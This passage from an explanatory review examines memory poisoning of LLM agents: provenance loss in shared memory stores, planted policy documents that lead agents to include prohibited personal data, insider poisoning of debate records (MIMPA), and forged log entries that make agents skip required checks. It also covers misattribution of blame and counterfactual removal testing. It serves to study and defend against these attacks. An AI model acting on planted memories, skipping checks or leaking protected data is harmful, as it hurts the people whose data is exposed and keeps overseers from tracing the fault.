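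This happened in 48 of the 49 combinations, though a single case among 350 was enough for a combination to count. The rates in those 48 ranged from 2.6% to 44.3%. On average, the system stored 26.0% of the unauthorised claims, and about two thirds of those it stored had lost the restriction that came with their source. The one combination where this did not happen had stored none of the claims.

The loss depends partly on the instructions given to the models. When Zhan and colleagues required the models to keep the claim, it ended up with too much authority in 55.8% of cases. Also telling the models to preserve the speaker, the uncertainty and any endorsement reduced this to 9.9%. The researchers still attribute the problem mainly to the models, because a clear instruction did not eliminate it.

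Summarising turns many episodes with known sources into one summary with none, so provenance is usually "the first casualty of consolidation", according to *Always-On Agents*. A log of who wrote the summary does not help much, because it would list the intake agent, a trusted member of the team, as the author of the 5,000-euro limit and omit the outsider.

Merging can destroy source records even when developers have tried to keep them. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), a report on a deployed memory system, describes a merging step that rebuilt each entry's metadata, the descriptive fields stored with its text, from a fixed list. The step silently dropped every field missing from the list, including a count of the evidence behind each lesson and a tag that another team relied on. A separate bug counted the same piece of evidence twice whenever the model repeated an item within a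 merge, which made some lessons look better supported than they were. Neither fault involved an attacker. The developers now run an automatic test to confirm that merging preserves the total amount of support.

*Agent Zero Memory* (2026) reports that Mem0 loses provenance when it updates an entry and Mastra has none left after it rewrites its log, while Supermemory keeps the source passage and Hindsight links each fact to its source. This comparison comes from the developers of a competing system, so it needs independent confirmation. If it is accurate, memories lose their source at this stage because of how some systems are designed, and other designs avoid it.

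Embedding can preserve whether a statement was hedged. Kwon examined the vectors from one embedding model and found that a simple classifier could tell hedged statements from unhedged ones without error, even for names it had not seen before. However, ranking by cosine similarity does not use this information. If extraction has already removed the sender from the text, the vector cannot preserve that detail, and only a separate database field can record who the sender was.

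Even a complete source field is useless to the agent if the program that assembles the context window copies only the text. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* that the model then has to guess the source and role of each entry while it writes its answer. In their example, someone asks how many screenplays Joanna has written. The retrieved memories mention her first screenplay, a later project and a recent work, and a model without information on how they are connected may count one script several times. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) notes that people make related mistakes, such as confusing what they were told with what they saw.

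### Can an agent tell planted from learned?

After these losses, an agent that retrieves an entry sees only its text. A planted entry can have exactly the same text as a learned one, and any test that uses only the text must treat identical texts alike, however intelligent the model that applies it. The agent therefore cannot tell two such entries apart. This argument depends on the agent seeing nothing but the text and on the two texts being identical.

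Zhan and colleagues gave seven models a stored claim without its source, followed by a request that could be completed only by using the claim. The correct response was a particular tool call if the original source had authority, and the same call was forbidden if it did not. The models made the call in 49.4% of the authorised cases and 50.3% of the unauthorised ones. The design made these rates nearly equal, since the models had no information that could distinguish the cases. The informative result is that the models acted on a claim about half the time with no idea where it came from.

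Some planted facts are harder to tell from real ones than others. A limit of 5 million euros would look absurd for an online shop, and a capable model might question it. A limit of 5,000 euros is plausible, and the model did not learn this shop's policy in training. Attackers therefore have more freedom with local, arbitrary facts, such as limits, contact addresses and personal preferences, than with claims about the wider world, which the model can compare with its general knowledge.

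An agent may also notice that a planted entry conflicts with something else it has retrieved. If both refund limits reach the context window, at least one must be wrong, but the agent cannot tell which from the conflict alone. Kwon tested a case where the memory falsely gave Alice administrator rights and a staff directory correctly listed her as a viewer. With the directory available, three models refused every improper request and still approved the legitimate ones. Kwon ensured that the directory was correct, so the test does not cover cases where the second source is itself out of date or poisoned.

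Sometimes the contradicting evidence is in the record from which the entry was derived. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examined 355 failures on tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. A judge model traced 52% of the failures to a memory that the agent had followed, and in 20% of all cases the memory was wrong. In one example, the agent had derived a rule from an earlier run whose record contradicted it. These were ordinary errors with no attacker involved, but an agent that retrieves only the rule cannot detect them.

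The premise that the agent sees only text is the weaker one, because it describes a design choice that developers could change. When Zhan and colleagues added the source to the wording of the memory, the rate at which models made the forbidden call fell to 40.5%. With a correct label in a separate field, it fell to 5.8%. Agents can thus distinguish between sources if they receive the information in a usable form.

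A source named in the text is a poor substitute for such a label, because whoever writes the entry also chooses which source to name. When Kwon added a false statement that Alice's rights came from the official "system of record", the agents granted improper access exactly as often as they did with the claim alone. The argument therefore applies to any entry whose origin the agent can learn only from its wording.

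### One false policy and three agents

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested a shared store that never records sources. Three agents produce reports for a company's executives. The first retrieves company policies, the second summarises what they require, and the third writes the report. All three search the same store, which contains 90 genuine documents, and each search returns the three closest matches. After every session, the system writes the agents' outputs back to the store.

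The attacker can upload one document and has no access to the models, their instructions or their queries. The document looks like a company policy. It leads the agents to include personal data in their reports, such as customer or patient numbers, that data protection rules say they should leave out. Ahad and colleagues describe what follows as the Trust Laundering Chain, which has four steps:

1. *Write.* The attacker uploads the document through the normal route.
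2. *Store.* The system embeds it without a source label, so it has the same standing as the company's own policies.
3. *Retrieve.* In later sessions, the agents' searches return it because it is relevant to their work.
4. *Comply.* An agent treats it as policy and includes the prohibited data.

The store keeps the document as the attacker wrote it, so this attack does not depend on extraction or summarising. The source is lost at the second step because nothing records it, which the labelling defence in the same paper is meant to fix. Ahad and colleagues say that LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI, three frameworks for building agents, all work this way by default. Idan Habler, a security researcher at Cisco, uses a similar term, "trust laundering", more broadly. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, he describes it as mixing untrusted data with trusted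 data until the result passes for normal reasoning. He adds that companies often assume a memory is accurate because it is permanent.

Ahad and colleagues prepared 70 such documents, 50 about finance and 20 about health records, and ran the agents with and without each one. The effect of a document is the difference between two shares:

effect = share of outputs with prohibited data when the document is present − share when it is absent

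For the main model, gpt-oss-20b, the effect averaged 69.2 percentage points across 65 documents. The researchers excluded the other five because the model included the prohibited data just as often without them. Counting those five as zero would lower the average to about 64 points. Four other open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, showed average effects between 50.8 and 64.3 points. Content filters at upload, at retrieval and on the finished report largely failed to catch the attack.

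The main model writes out its reasoning separately from its answer, so the researchers could see how it justified the violations. In 59 of the 65 cases, the model cited the planted document in its reasoning as the authority for including the data. In the other six, it included the data without mentioning the document. Written reasoning does not always show what drives a model's behaviour, but here it agrees with the comparison between runs with and without the document.

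A second experiment followed the agents over 20 sessions. It used 14 documents and four of the models, which gave 56 combinations. With v₀ as the share of outputs that break the rule at the start and v_T as the share at session T, the researchers calculated how much of the initial safety remained:

remaining safety = (1 − v_T) / (1 − v₀)

The ratio divides the share of outputs that followed the rule later by the share that did at the start, so a fall from 60% to 12% would give 0.12 / 0.60 = 0.2. The measured average was 0.193 after five sessions, 0.185 after ten and 0.193 after twenty. In runs without a planted document, safety rose slightly, to about 1.14. In 36 of the 56 combinations, every output broke the rule by the fifth session.

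The researchers selected these 14 documents for their strong initial effect, so the results describe a successful attack rather than a typical one. The experiment is also a weak test of whether writing outputs back to the store strengthened the effect. By the tenth session, a single agent was already breaking the rule every time in 58.9% of the combinations, so the rate in those combinations could not rise.

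The study's exact figures are uncertain. A literal search for the names of the prohibited fields found them in only 19.5% of outputs. Including a judge model's verdicts raises the figure to 87.7%, because the judge also counted data that appeared under another description. Most of the measured harm therefore depends on the judge's verdicts. The memory store was also small, and other attacks often became weaker when the store held more legitimate entries.

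The models were also small, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, and a leading model might not accept a policy that these accepted. One of the five, gpt-oss-20b, generated many of the planted documents and then served as the main agent. It showed the largest effect, possibly because it is unusually likely to accept text in its own style. The other four models did not write any of the documents, but they were also misled in many cases.

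The evidence that people would accept the documents is harder to judge. Three reviewers, who believed they were checking submissions to a company's policy collection, rated the machine-written documents for plausibility and for how concerning they were. The paper's stated cutoff keeps documents that score 2.5 or less for concern, but its scale defines 5 as "no concern whatsoever". Together, these would select the documents that worried the reviewers most, so one of them is presumably a misprint. The reviewers did not rate the documents that the researchers wrote by hand.

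### Blaming the model for a fault in memory

A company that discovers the violations has to find out what caused them. Ahad and colleagues applied three automated methods to 64 cases in which the planted document was the known cause. The methods come from earlier research on identifying which agent in a team caused a failure and when.

| Method | Verdict | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | Memory in 32 cases, the model in 32 | 32 of 64 |
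| Binary search | The model in all 64 | 0 of 64 |
| Step by step | "Memory ambiguous" in all 64 | 0 of 64 |

A company that relied on the binary search would retrain or replace its model but leave the document in the store. The violations would then return, and the company might well retrain again. Ahad and colleagues call this the Misattribution Gap.

Only one of the three methods blamed the model for all 64 failures, although Ahad and colleagues write in the abstract that "the attribution system" did. The step-by-step method did not clearly blame either the model or the memory. The all-at-once method was right in 32 cases, or half. Ahad and colleagues compare this with an accuracy of 53.5% on ordinary failures and conclude that memory attacks are harder to attribute. But at 53.5%, the method would have been right in about 34 cases, only two more, and chance easily explains that difference.

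The result for the binary search is certainly not due to chance. If a method has a 53.5% probability of being right each time, the probability of 64 errors in a row is

(1 − 0.535)⁶⁴ ≈ 5 × 10⁻²²

This calculation rules out bad luck but doesn't explain the failure. The binary search may have been unable to identify memory as a cause. The all-at-once method evidently could, since it did so 32 times, but the published results contain no case where the binary search did. The test also included no cases where the model was at fault. A method that blames the model regardless of the evidence would produce the same 64 verdicts as one that examined each case and was misled by the evidence.

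### What session logs can show

Ahad and colleagues also offer a proof that the confusion is unavoidable. They consider one system with a sound model and a poisoned store, and another with a clean store and a misaligned model, meaning one whose training has left it with a harmful tendency. According to their theorem, the second system can produce exactly the same session logs as the first, in which case no audit of the model could tell them apart.

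In their proof, Ahad and colleagues start with the logs of the poisoned system. They replace the planted document with harmless filler and assume a model trained to break the rule as often as the poisoned system did. The outputs of the two systems then look alike and the filters raise no alarm in either, so they conclude that the logs are indistinguishable.

That follows only if the logs contain nothing but outputs and filter verdicts. But the proof defines a session log to include the texts each agent retrieved, and these differ, since one log contains a false policy and the other filler. An auditor who compared the retrieved texts with the company's official policies could spot the false one. The theorem also does not cover an inspection of the store itself, which still contains the planted document.

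Another step in the proof is doubtful. It assumes that giving the filler a vector of the same length as the planted document's will make the searches return it in the same position. Cosine similarity ignores length, so equal length does not guarantee the same position.

According to the theorem, red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, also cannot tell the two systems apart. But testers could run the model with an empty store or one they have checked. A misaligned model would keep breaking the rule, whereas a sound model would stop. Ahad and colleagues make this comparison when they measure the effect of each document.

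Even granting these objections, someone who sees only what the agents produced cannot tell whether the fault lies in the model or in its memory. To find out, an investigator has to look at what the agents read, or change it and see whether their output changes.

### Finding the entry by removing it

Ahad and colleagues propose Counterfactual Composition Testing for such investigations. It checks whether the harm would have occurred without a particular entry. The test first runs the agents three times with the full store. If the violation occurs in at least two runs, the test removes the most frequently retrieved entry and runs the agents three more times. If the violation persists, the test restores that entry and removes the next one. It identifies the first entry whose removal stops the violation.

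In the refund example, an investigator would repeat the customer's request for 1,200 euros, removing a different memory entry each time. The refunds agent still pays at once without the entry about refunds to the customer's card, but without the planted limit it finds the true limit of 500 euros and asks a manager. The method works even when the source record is missing, because the investigator does not need to know who wrote the planted entry or recognise it as false.

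The researchers ran the test on 25 attacks, built from eight planted documents and three models, and on 14 harmless scenarios. In one attack the violation did not recur, so there was nothing to trace. The test identified the responsible document in 21 of the other 24, or 87.5%, and raised no false alarms. A forensic tool that examines the content of entries identified none of the responsible documents.

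The researchers reached this result after six rounds of experiments. Between rounds, they repeated more of the runs to reduce random variation and replaced one troublesome document. The detection rate over all 25 attacks ranged from 76% to 84% across the rounds, and two rounds produced one false alarm each. Because the procedure changed between rounds, the final figures are probably somewhat too favorable. A test on new documents, with the procedure fixed in advance, would give a better estimate.

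The test can also require many runs of the whole team. For a store with 91 entries, it could take up to 276 runs, three for the initial check and three for each entry. Starting with the most frequently retrieved entries usually shortens the search, but a full search could still be impractical for a store with many thousands of entries.

All three misses involved gpt-oss-20b and health records. The model kept including patient identifiers after the researchers removed the planted document, apparently because of clinical vocabulary in the outputs of earlier sessions.

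Copies of a planted fact create a similar problem. If an agent has saved the false refund limit in two entries, removing either one leaves the other, so the refund still goes through without approval and the test fails to identify either entry as the cause. An investigator could remove entries in combination, but the number of combinations doubles with each entry in the store.

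## Why agents believe planted memories and present them as their own

Operators have trouble tracing a planted entry partly because the agents that use it treat it as something they already know. Researchers can only infer what an agent believes from whether it asserts a claim when asked, whether it acts on the claim, and sometimes how much probability the model gives the claim compared with the alternatives. An agent can believe a planted memory in this limited sense, whether or not a model has anything like a person's convictions.

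### Four ways to present a planted fact

When people say that a poisoned agent cites the planted fact as its own knowledge, they could be describing any of four kinds of answer. Suppose the customer who received 1,200 euros asks the refunds agent why no manager had to approve the payment.

| Kind of answer | What the refunds agent might say | Where to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Bare statement | Only refunds above 5,000 euros need approval | No particular place |
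| Appeal to memory | Our stored policy sets the limit at 5,000 euros | The entry in the store |
| Claimed experience | We have paid refunds like this before without a manager | The records of earlier sessions |
| Claimed reasoning | I compared our past refunds and concluded that the limit is 5,000 euros | The agent's reasoning |

An investigator can go straight to the false entry if the agent says it got the claim from memory, but will wrongly look for the fault in the model if the agent says it reasoned its way to the claim.

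Most experiments record only an agent's final answer or action, which can show at most that the agent stated the false fact without saying where it came from. Li and colleagues, for example, found that agents with no other source asserted an uncontested false memory in 97% to 99% of tests. Agents do cite memory in their written reasoning, where the main model tested by Ahad and colleagues cited the planted policy in 59 of 65 cases. Several attacks forge an agent's past experience, but their results mostly cover what the agent retrieves or does, and seldom how it explains itself. There is no known published test of whether agents present a planted memory as their own reasoning.

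### Retrieved text and the model's own knowledge

A model can draw an answer from its training or from the text in its context window. Developers often want the context to take precedence, since it holds local facts such as a shop's refund policy. But when a model favors its context, a false memory there can also override correct information from its training.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tested how much a model's acceptance of a false claim depends on the claim's stated source. The researchers presented the same false claim as the belief of the user, of a neutral third party, or of an apparently credible source such as an expert or a reference work. Models changed their answers far more often for the credible source than for the user, even when the claim conflicted with their prior knowledge. The claim was particularly influential when it appeared as the official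 result of a lookup tool, but most models were nearly as likely to change their answers when a user reported that the tool had returned that result. The apparent evidence for a claim therefore seems to matter more than whether it arrives in a tool result or a user message.

Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, examined the channel more closely with one model, Claude Opus 5. The model had to give the colour code assigned to a named item, or abstain if it had too little information. The codes were arbitrary, so the model could not have learned them in training. In most conditions, the conversation contained a wrong code for the item.

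| Where the wrong code appeared | Trials in which the model adopted it |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 of 24 |
| An earlier statement by the assistant | 0 of 22; 0 of 24 in a repeat |
| A tool result | 14 of 24; 7 of 24 in a repeat |
| A tool result marked as unchecked | 15 of 24 |
| A tool result announced in advance | 57 of 60 |
| Plain text announced in advance | 60 of 60 |

In the last two rows, plain text did as well as tool results once the user had announced both records and asked the model to inspect them. The other rows alone would suggest that tool results have special authority, but the model seems to have adopted whatever the task presented as a record to consult. Memory systems usually present retrieved entries in much the same way.

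In a separate run, Bronder gave the model a reliable checking tool. The model used it in all 144 conversations and never adopted a wrong code. The instructions also differed in that run, so the tool may not explain the whole improvement. All of these results come from one model on one artificial task, and the adoption rate for tool results halved between runs four days apart.

The wording of a memory also affects whether an agent accepts it. Kwon gave five models the false claim that Alice was an administrator and varied its source and its certainty. When the claim was stated as fact, all five granted improper access in 81% of cases. Attributing the same confident claim to a user barely changed the rate for four models but lowered it to 47% for Claude Haiku. Saying that Alice was "probably" an administrator lowered the rate to zero for two models and to between 24% and 40% for the other three.

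The source mattered much less in this test than in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, possibly because Alice was an invented employee and the models had no prior information about her. A model that already has an answer can weigh it against the credibility of the source, but a model without one may accept a claim just because it is stated confidently.

### A false claim inside a successful record

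A team of agents should be harder to mislead than a single agent, because its members can challenge one another. Ahn and Chang tested whether shared memory undermines this protection in *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface*. In their experiment, three agents running the same model debate a multiple-choice question. Each agent answers alone in the first round, then reads the other two answers in the second and can revise its own. The majority answer becomes the team's answer. Before each debate, the agents receive records of similar questions that the team has already answered correctly.

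One of the agents is malicious, but it can only take part in the discussion and cannot edit the store. While the team works on an earlier question, the malicious agent helps it reach the correct answer but also makes a false claim about a later question. Because the team answers correctly, the system saves the whole discussion as a success, including the false claim. Ahn and Chang call this the Multi-Agent Insider Memory Poisoning Attack (MIMPA). It works because a correct final answer does not prove that every statement in the discussion was true.

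The researchers used 100 target questions from each of three benchmarks. MMLU-Pro contains academic questions that require reasoning, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and MedMCQA comes from medical entrance exams. The attack succeeds if the team chooses a particular wrong answer to a question that it answers correctly without an attack.

The table gives results for gpt-5.4-nano. In the "said directly" condition, nobody has planted anything, and the malicious agent argues for the false claim when the target question comes up. In the "attacker absent" condition, the planted record is in the store, but an honest agent replaces the malicious one. In the full attack, the malicious agent is present and urges the others to apply the planted claim. The last three columns divide the full attack into stages and show the percentage of cases that passed each stage, out of those that passed the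 previous one.

| Memory and benchmark | Said directly | Planted, attacker absent | Full attack | Stored | Then retrieved | Then effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, MMLU-Pro | 3.6% | 22.9% | 32.5% | 98.8% | 86.6% | 38.0% |
| Basic, TruthfulQA | 18.1% | 60.2% | 79.5% | 100.0% | 96.4% | 82.5% |
| Basic, MedMCQA | 11.9% | 49.3% | 79.1% | 98.5% | 100.0% | 80.3% |
| G-Memory, MMLU-Pro | 2.5% | 9.9% | 22.2% | 95.1% | 55.8% | 41.9% |
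| G-Memory, TruthfulQA | 25.3% | 13.9% | 34.2% | 98.7% | 51.3% | 67.5% |
| G-Memory, MedMCQA | 10.5% | 18.4% | 39.5% | 94.7% | 58.3% | 71.4% |

The basic memory returns the three most similar records word for word. G-Memory, an existing system for teams of agents, organises past discussions in layers and returns one successful discussion and three general lessons. It made the attack less effective mainly because it returned the planted record only about half the time.

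With the basic memory, the planted record misled the team far more often than direct argument did, even after the attacker had left. In two earlier insider attacks, a malicious agent argues for a wrong answer or introduces subtle errors during the debate. These attacks succeeded at most 18.1% of the time with the basic memory and 20.3% with G-Memory.

The setup favoured the attacker in some respects. The attacker knew the whole sequence of questions in advance and could plant its claim in up to three of the ten discussions before the target, so the planted records competed with few legitimate ones. Ahn and Chang ran each condition only once.

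### Why some answers resist better

Once the team had retrieved a planted record, the full attack succeeded in 38.0% of cases on MMLU-Pro, compared with more than 80% on the other two benchmarks. Ahn and Chang attribute this to the kind of question. An agent can often work out an MMLU-Pro answer step by step without relying on the memory, and its result may contradict the planted record. It cannot work out by reasoning alone which drug is dangerous for a certain patient, or who first said a famous sentence. It cannot work out the refund limit that way either.

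The number of answer options does not seem to explain the gap. TruthfulQA has only two, so any mistake counts as a success for the attacker, while MMLU-Pro has up to ten. But overall accuracy, which counts every wrong answer, shows the same pattern, falling with the basic memory by 31 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, 55 on MedMCQA and 67 on TruthfulQA.

Some agents followed a planted memory even after working out the correct answer. In one MMLU-Pro case, an agent correctly calculated a net price of $4,210.78 but chose $4,738.42 because the planted record appeared to cover this type of discount. In a MedMCQA case, an agent recognised which drug doctors should avoid in a patient with heart disease, but it followed the stored guidance and named a different one. When the attacker made the same claim directly, the honest agents refuted it. In both cases, the agent appealed to memory while acknowledging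 evidence against it, which looks more like deferring to the memory than believing it.

The protection also depends on the model. With Gemma4-31B, the full attack on MMLU-Pro succeeded 87.8% of the time under the basic memory, almost as often as on TruthfulQA (92.6%) and MedMCQA (89.9%). A model may accept planted memories even if it usually rejects false claims in debate. Such claims succeeded against Gemma in at most 7.6% of cases, and Gemma was better at rejecting them than gpt-5.4-nano.

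Ahn and Chang also added an auditing agent to read the discussions afterwards and score how suspicious they looked. They counted an attack as successful only if the auditor flagged neither the target discussion nor any of the three discussions selected for planting.

| Benchmark | Basic memory, before and after auditing | G-Memory, before and after auditing |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 32.5% → 15.7% | 22.2% → 7.4% |
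| TruthfulQA | 79.5% → 45.8% | 34.2% → 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 79.1% → 67.2% | 39.5% → 27.6% |

The auditor had the same difficulty as the team. It did best when it could compare a claim with reasoning in the transcript, and it struggled with specialised medical claims. With the basic memory, it flagged a planting discussion in only 3.0% of MedMCQA cases. The researchers applied it only to discussions from the full attack, so its false alarm rate is unknown. It might also catch fewer attacks if the malicious agent were absent from the target discussion, because there would be less suspicious behaviour.

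### Does the apparent origin make a claim credible?

Ahn and Chang conclude that the false claim is more credible because it seems to come from the team's own successful experience. The basic memory adds to this impression by introducing its records as past work that led to a "verified successful outcome". G-Memory introduces them as the agent's own past successes.

However, a planted claim and one that an agent makes in the debate differ in more than their apparent origin:

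- *Timing.* Retrieved records reach every agent before it gives its first answer. A claim made in the debate reaches the honest agents only in the second round, when they have already committed to an answer.
- *Repetition.* Up to three retrieved records can contain the claim, and they remain in the context window for both rounds. The malicious agent's argument reaches the others in a single message.
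- *Wording.* The planted text also identifies the question to which the claim applies and presents it as a narrow exception. The attacker who speaks directly has only the claim itself.
- *Votes.* The attacker who speaks directly also votes, so it needs to win over only one of the two honest agents. With the attacker absent, two of three honest agents have to choose the wrong answer.

The voting rule works against the planted record, so it cannot explain the record's success. Differences in wording explain some of the effect, but probably not all of it. When Ahn and Chang reduced the planted text to the bare claim, the attack with the attacker present still succeeded in 20.5% of MMLU-Pro cases, 56.6% of TruthfulQA cases and 55.2% of MedMCQA cases. Direct argument succeeded in only 3.6%, 18.1% and 11.9%. Timing and repetition remain possible explanations.

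The timing of the false claim could matter a great deal. On the 255 target questions that Gemma answered correctly without an attack, honest agents with a planted record in the context window gave the attacker's answer an average probability of 0.61 in the first round, before they had read anything from the attacker. In the second round, the average was 0.59 without the attacker and 0.86 with it. When the attacker only argued directly, with no planted record, the second-round average was 0.03. By then, the honest agents had already worked out an answer without seeing the claim, and most had probably seen another honest agent agree.

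G-Memory produced one result in the opposite direction. On TruthfulQA, direct argument succeeded in 25.3% of cases and the planted record alone in only 13.9%. These percentages correspond to 20 and 11 of 79 questions, a difference small enough that chance could explain it. G-Memory also returned the planted record for only about 40 of the 79. If all 11 successes came from those questions, and the system returned the same records whether or not the attacker was present, the success rate after retrieval was

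11 / 40 = 27.5%

This is close to the 25.3% for direct argument, so the record's apparent origin gave it little or no advantage here. The same calculation gives 18.6% for MMLU-Pro, compared with 2.5% for direct argument, and 33.3% for MedMCQA, compared with 10.5%. With Gemma, the planted record was more effective than direct argument on all three benchmarks, with 16.0% compared with 3.2% on TruthfulQA.

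The attention analysis adds little evidence that agents trust planted memories. Attention weights show how strongly a model draws on each part of the earlier text as it produces the next word. In a single medical case, a Gemma agent gave the attacker's direct argument 0.35 times as much attention per word fragment as the other honest agent's answer. When the memory held a planted record, the false claim received 2.60 times as much attention as the rest of the retrieved memory, and the ratio for the attacker's argument rose to 0.76. These results are consistent with the agent trusting the record more, but the planted text also described the question the agent was answering, and a model may attend to a relevant passage whether or not it trusts it.

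A better test would give agents the same text in the same position and the same number of copies, and change only the description of where it came from. Neither paper on source labels ran this test on a team's shared records, and their results differ. Kwon found that labels barely mattered for an unfamiliar fact, whereas *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* found that a credible source helped a claim override a model's prior knowledge. The benchmark questions are closer to the second case, because the agents answered them correctly without the attack. The apparent origin of planted memories therefore plausibly explains part of why agents believe them, but MIMPA does not show how much.

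### Planted successes and forged checks

Other attacks more directly fake an agent's past experience. Srivastava and He (2025), in *MemoryGraft*, planted records of supposedly successful tasks so that an agent using them as worked examples would copy their unsafe shortcuts. *MemoryGraft* calls this tendency to copy retrieved successes the semantic imitation heuristic.

One test of the attack used a data-analysis agent running GPT-4o. The attacker could not edit the agent's memory but could supply documentation that the agent would read, with code that it would run. The resulting store held 100 harmless records and 10 planted ones that described unsafe shortcuts as validated practice. The planted records were about 9% of the store, but they made up 23 of the 48 records (47.9%) that the agent retrieved across 12 ordinary requests.

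This result concerns retrieval, not whether the agent imitated the records it retrieved. Srivastava and He write that the agent adopted the unsafe shortcuts, but they don't report how often. They also wrote both the planted records and the test requests, which covered some of the same topics. The MINJA attack provides better evidence of imitation, because most responses to other users' questions about the victim repeated the planted reasoning. Dash and colleagues found weaker effects for false precedents.

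Some agents keep a log of past decisions and the reasons for them, which is even closer to an agent's own thinking. In *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) forged entries in this kind of log. The entries state that a required check has already taken place, and a later session may then skip it. In the refund example, a forged entry might record that the refunds agent had already confirmed a manager's approval. The attack requires that the attacker can write to the memory and label the entries as the agent's own.

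The researchers ran 50 trials in each condition. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted carefully with an empty memory and took the unsafe action with the forged entries. A health-record agent skipped validation in every trial with each of three models. A question-answering agent skipped its check in 52% of trials, and a shopping agent did so in 48%. Karamchandani and colleagues suggest that the health-record agent was more vulnerable because it had a simple choice and saw nothing that contradicted the forged log. The other two agents could see search results or product listings.

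The researchers say that the agents treated the forged entries as their own earlier work. The agents did skip the checks in the trials, but this may not have been because the entries appeared to be their own. An agent might trust another agent's note just as much if it said that the check was complete. Testing this would require presenting the same entry under another agent's name. The researchers also did not record how the agents justified skipping the check, so the experiment cannot show whether they would present the forged reasoning as their own.

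Altered images can also plant false memories of past conversations. Bouzidi, Mkpong and Al Faruque (2026), in *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?*, made imperceptible changes to images that users shared with an assistant. The assistant's later answers about those conversations reflected the attacker's content in 61.6% of cases where the surrounding conversation had described the true image, and in 58.4% where it had not. The assistant might remember a healthy meal as a high-calorie one. The agent then gives a false account of a real event, and the user may have little reason to doubt it.

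### Asking a model where a statement came from

Few experiments require a memory system to identify the origin of what it has stored. *Is it my preference?* (2026) did so for assistants that interact with other people as well as their own users. As each memory system saved an attacker's planted entries, it had to label each one as belonging to its own user or to someone else. Mem0 attributed 92.4% of them to its own user, and A-MEM and Hindsight attributed all of them to theirs. The systems therefore made the mistake while writing the memory, and an agent that later presented such an entry as its user's preference would be repeating that mistake.

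Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, asked six open models whether words in a set of pairs had come from the user or from the model itself. The user had supplied both words in some pairs, and the model had produced the second word in the others. When asked immediately, the models always recognised their own words.

After a whole block of pairs, the models did much worse. Without feedback, they correctly identified 76.34% of the user's words but only 38.46% of their own. This difference mostly reflects a bias toward answering "the user". Most of the models could barely tell the two sources apart, even though the earlier exchanges were still part of the conversation. Llama 3.3 70B did considerably better.

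A model that presents a planted fact as its own conclusion mistakes outside information for its own. The models in this test usually made the opposite mistake and attributed their own words to the user. But feedback on earlier answers almost removed this bias on average, and in one version of the immediate test, the smallest model claimed about half of the user's words as its own. Remembering who supplied a word is much simpler than explaining a decision, so these results cannot show how an agent would account for a planted refund limit.

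Models may also place more trust in text they take to be their own. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models judged the same action as safer or more correct if it appeared in their own earlier turn of the conversation. Simply telling a model that it had written the text did not produce this effect.

A retrieved memory usually reaches the model as new text with a description attached, which is closer to telling the model that it wrote the text. So the bias may have little influence on how agents treat their memories. Bronder's results are another reason for caution, since Claude Opus 5 never adopted a code merely because the assistant had asserted it earlier. There is better evidence that agents accept planted memories because the memories are relevant, confidently worded and uncontradicted than because they seem to be the agent's own.

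An agent that presents a planted memory as its own reasoning can be partly right. An agent poisoned through MINJA produced the stored reasoning itself, so if it later said it had worked out the answer, it would be wrong only about where the premise came from.

### The comparison with human memory

Psychologists call the process of judging where a memory came from source monitoring. Ranjan and colleagues explain that people rely partly on the qualities of the memory itself. Memories of real events tend to contain more sensory detail, while memories of imagined events tend to contain more traces of the thinking that produced them. These clues are unreliable, and people sometimes remember an imagined event as real.

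Cryptomnesia is a failure of source monitoring in which someone recalls another person's idea and mistakes it for a new idea of their own. A songwriter might believe she composed a tune that she had heard years before. This is the closest human parallel to claimed reasoning, because the person remembers the content but sincerely misidentifies its origin. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* draws another parallel, with the sleeper effect, in which a claim continues to influence people after they have forgotten that its source was unreliable. A shared store can produce a similar result when it keeps a refund limit supplied by an outsider but drops the outsider's name.

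The comparison with human cryptomnesia fits a shared store less well than a single agent's memory. A songwriter with cryptomnesia once heard the tune, but the refunds agent never saw the document that the intake agent read. The refunds agent is more like an employee who finds an unsigned note in the office handbook and assumes it states company policy. The employee has not misremembered anything, and trying to remember would not reveal who wrote the note.

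Unlike human memory, a memory store can record the source of each entry in a separate field when the entry is written. That permanent label can be read years later, even if the agent that wrote the entry is no longer running.

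## When agents repeat one another and copies pass for confirmation

A record of sources also matters when several entries agree. If three entries in the shop's shared memory give the refund limit as 5,000 euros, an agent that reads them may conclude that the limit is well established. That is reasonable if each entry has its own source, but not if two of them repeat the first.

### Independent reports and copies

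Two reports support a claim independently if an error in one does not make the same error in the other more likely. A memo from the shop's manager and a record of how the shop handled an earlier refund could be independent evidence of the limit. A copy is wrong whenever the report it repeats is wrong, even if it uses different words. An entry's lineage is the chain of copying and derivation that links it to its original source. If the lineages of three entries lead back to one document, the entries are one piece of evidence.

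Bayes' rule gives the size of the difference. Suppose an agent starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the limit is 5,000 euros, which is a probability of 20%. Suppose also that a report of this limit is four times as likely if the limit is real as if it is not. Each independent report then multiplies the odds by 4:

three independent reports: 1/4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16, or odds of 16 to 1 (94%)

one report and two copies: 1/4 × 4 × 1 × 1 = 1, or odds of 1 to 1 (50%)

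A copy leaves the odds unchanged because the copying agent would repeat the report whether or not it was true. An agent that mistakes two copies for independent reports will be 94% sure of a claim that has a 50% chance of being true. With five copies, it would be 99.9% sure, but the chance would still be 50%.

Many real cases fall between these extremes. If the complaints agent checks the limit against the manager's memo before repeating it, its report adds some evidence. But two agents that run the same model may misread two separate documents in the same way, so their errors are not necessarily independent.

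### How write-back creates copies

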